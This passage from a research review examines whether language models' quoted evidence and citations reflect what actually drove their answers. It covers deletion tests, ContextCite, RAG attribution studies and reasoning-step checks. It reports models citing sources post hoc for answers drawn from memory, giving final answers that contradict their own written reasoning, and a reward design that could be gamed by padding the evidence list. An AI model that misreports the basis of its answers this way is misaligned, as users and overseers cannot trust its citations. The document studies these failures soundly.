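Comprehensiveness is the share of inputs whose label changes in step 3. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same in step 4, so a high value is good, unlike in the ERASER formula. Counting labels works even when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but it misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same.

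In one Arabic example, the claim is that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. Qwen quoted only the words for "its capital is Cairo", and hiding them changed the verdict from "supports" to "not enough info". The human rationale was longer, so the quotation matched it poorly even though the verdict depended on the quoted words.

The main experiment varied the language of the explanation. The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and the model had to explain its label either in the same language or in English. The quotations stayed in the language of the input. These are Qwen's results for Hindi, with English inputs for comparison:

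| Task | Input | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (large is good) | Sufficiency (large is good) | Match with human rationale (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | English | English | 0.271 | 0.618 | 0.198 |
| FEVER | Hindi | Hindi | 0.579 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| FEVER | Hindi | English | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.243 |
| e-SNLI | English | English | 0.657 | 0.312 | 0.595 |
| e-SNLI | Hindi | Hindi | 0.719 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
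| e-SNLI | Hindi | English | 0.461 | 0.387 | 0.467 |

Explaining in English instead of the input language lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. Accuracy hardly changed, and the quotations matched the human rationales better in 16 of the 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the quotations became neat summaries that could stand alone, but that the label no longer depended on them.

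Another possible explanation is that the instruction to explain in English also applied when the model relabelled the masked text, and may have made the label less likely to change whichever words were missing. Comprehensiveness, which counts labels that change, would then fall, and sufficiency, which counts labels that stay the same, would rise, even if the quotations were no worse. Masking random words under both instructions would show whether this happened.

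The first row may matter most for ordinary fact-checking. When the claim, evidence and explanation were all in English, hiding the quoted evidence changed only 27% of Qwen's FEVER verdicts and 20% of Llama's. The other verdicts may have depended on unquoted text, memory or a default label, and the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

A tester can also look for the influential text without asking the model to quote anything. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the context and record how likely the model is to produce its original answer each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

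log-odds of the original answer ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

Here sᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. On three datasets, including HotpotQA, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. It would be useful to compare ContextCite's scores with a model's quotations, because a quoted sentence with a score near zero probably had little influence on the answer.

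However, the formula adds up separate effects, so, like SHAP, it gives the same scores for the earlier "and" and "or" classifiers and can't show which of them has to combine A and B.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Systems that search for documents before answering usually attach citations to their statements. Most evaluations check only whether the cited document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if it passes this check, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. If a model states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that supports this, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

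Unlike the definitions for classifiers, this one requires the cited document to support the statement. If a model misread a document and cited it, the citation would count as unfaithful, even if it showed where the mistake came from.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

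The 57% figure in the paper's summary measures how often planted text led to a citation. The summary is misleading when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the figure doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment does show that a few matching words in a document on the right topic are often enough to get it cited.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the thing named in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most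 decisive. The model may therefore decide whether to cite in parallel with working out the answer.

A parallel process can still pick the right source by matching names, since a document about Uganda is a likely source for an answer about Uganda. But name matching works poorly for multi-hop evidence. In the Panax example, E4 is about Carpentaria, which does not appear in the claim. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, Llama answered 55% correctly but cited all the required documents and no others only 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the components that promote citation raised this rate to 2.4%. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using the citation marker.

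### Answers from memory

A model's prior knowledge complicates all these tests. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 judge claims without any evidence, and it gave a verdict on about half of them and answered "not enough evidence" for the rest. Bernardelle and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did almost as well on HoVer without the evidence as with it. Deng and colleagues tracked a model's internal activations as they removed evidence in rounds. The activations moved towards those the model produces when it reads only the claim, though on a dataset of scientific claims the measure of this shift rose only from 0.427 to 0.456.

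A model that already knows the answer resembles the "or" classifier because it can get the answer from either memory or the passage. A comprehensiveness close to zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore change the passages instead of deleting them. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and ask the model the question again. They classify the answer as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original.

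Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as to answers from the passages. Readers therefore can't recognise an answer from memory by a missing citation.

Models were more likely to rely on memory when they could answer without the passages, but even then they usually followed the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the answers, and it still followed the altered passage for 191 of these. A good score without evidence therefore justifies further tests but doesn't prove that a model ignores its evidence.

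The test shows which source a model follows when its memory and the passage disagree, which may not be the source it used when they agreed. A model could answer from memory at first and then follow a passage that contradicts that memory. The result also depends on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date moved by two to five years and in 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model repeated the false number but also gave the true one and disputed the source. Current commercial models are much stronger and would probably detect more of the changes. Testers could still run the test on them, since it needs only their answers.

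Abbas and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect which answers came from memory. They used a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, though with only 35 answers from memory, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.61. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79 over six models. That is still too weak for practical use, because answers from memory are so rare that at least half of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

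Programs that check whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance either. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory picking a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it can't explain their result, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated number in none of the answers from memory and in 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages, so a simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The programs probably failed because they don't detect wrong dates.

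### Steps that the documents support

Some researchers use "faithful" differently, to mean that the documents support each step of the model's written reasoning. This is a standard for good reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) call a step faithful if it uses only evidence that the question requires. They train a model by rewarding only the supported steps in good answers and penalising only the unsupported steps in bad ones. A second model checks whether each step is supported. They also remove one necessary document from some questions and reward the model for declining to answer those questions.

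During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that were faithful rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Compared with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, FaithRL lowered the rate of wrong answers given instead of refusals from 14.4% to 7.3%, averaged over three multi-hop datasets. Accuracy was about the same, at 82.4% and 82.8%.

These are improvements, but the step score is closer to plausibility than to the faithfulness of an explanation. Gui and colleagues assume that each question has a single set of required evidence. A model that took the detour through the islands in the Panax example would get no credit for those steps, even if it reasoned validly and reported its reasoning accurately.

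Supported steps also don't guarantee a supported answer. In one example from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* by Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), the question is whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. The model correctly finds that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960. It concludes that *Moonstruck*'s director is older, but then answers *Please Give*.

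Chu and colleagues had people examine 2,598 responses from three models to multi-hop questions. In 313 responses, the reasoning either addressed the wrong question or didn't establish the answer given. In 145 of these, the evidence supported every step. Three automatic checkers that compare statements with evidence caught at most 11% of the 145 when limited to flagging at most 5% of good responses. The best checker caught 41% of the responses with an unsupported step.

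Chu and colleagues distinguish their criteria from faithfulness to the model's actual process, but one kind of failure is relevant to both. In 69 of the 145 responses, as in the film example, the written reasoning established the correct answer but the model gave a different one, so its answer didn't follow from that reasoning. To address this, Chu and colleagues keep the question and evidence fixed, change the reasoning, and train the model to change its answer accordingly.

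Laying out the reasoning in detail doesn't establish this link by itself. In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to check HoVer claims by listing evidence and intermediate conclusions as a graph, with arrows showing what depends on what. They state that they don't test the arrows by intervening on them. Part of the reward also grows with the number of pieces of evidence listed minus the number of conclusions, so the model can increase its reward by listing evidence it didn't need.

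Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025), in *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, ran deletion tests on a task with intermediate steps. The task is to decide whether evidence shows that a product meets the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Language models wrote the training material, in which arguments connect each claim to its evidence. The classifiers were older models such as BERT, and post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP supplied the explanations, so the tests did not cover models that quote their own evidence.

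Adding the intermediate steps to the input improved comprehensiveness for some combinations of classifier and explanation method, but it improved sufficiency only for RoBERTa, with two of the methods. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the steps make the classifier more explainable, which overstates these mixed results.

They also report that comprehensiveness is higher when the classifier is right, for a simpler version of the task. With LIME and BERT, it averaged 0.694 for correct predictions, 0.323 for incorrect ones and 0.414 overall. Those averages are possible only if about three-quarters of the predictions were wrong, which doesn't fit BERT's F1 of 0.83. Either the explanations came from an unusual sample or the columns show something else, so this comparison is not reliable evidence.

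### Do the quoted words come from the cited passages?

For a model that quotes its evidence, consistency would mean that the quoted words come from the passages it cites. A language model can also invent a quotation, whereas a mask can only mark words that are in the input. A consistency score for quotations would therefore need to count invented words separately from words taken from an uncited passage. It would also need to handle phrases that appear in more than one passage. For example, "Gulf of Carpentaria" appears in both E1 and E5, so a text search can't show which one the model copied it from.

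None of these studies applies Si and colleagues' consistency score to quotations, although others may have. The nearest measurement is by Abbas and colleagues. When the four larger models took a number from the passages and cited a source, a cited passage contained that number in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases. This covers only one number per answer and doesn't show whether an uncited passage also contained it. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures how well the titles a model cites match the titles in the annotated evidence. It calls this citation fidelity, but it is a measure of plausibility. The paper separately tests whether removing each source changes the answer or the citations.

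A cited passage can contain words from a claim without supporting it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model generates the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The document contains the word "Berlin" but no evidence that Berlin is the capital.

Software could enforce consistency by rejecting any quotation that isn't in a cited passage, which would make the sources easier to check. But this wouldn't make the verdict depend on the quotations, because the model could reach the same verdict from memory and then copy a suitable sentence.
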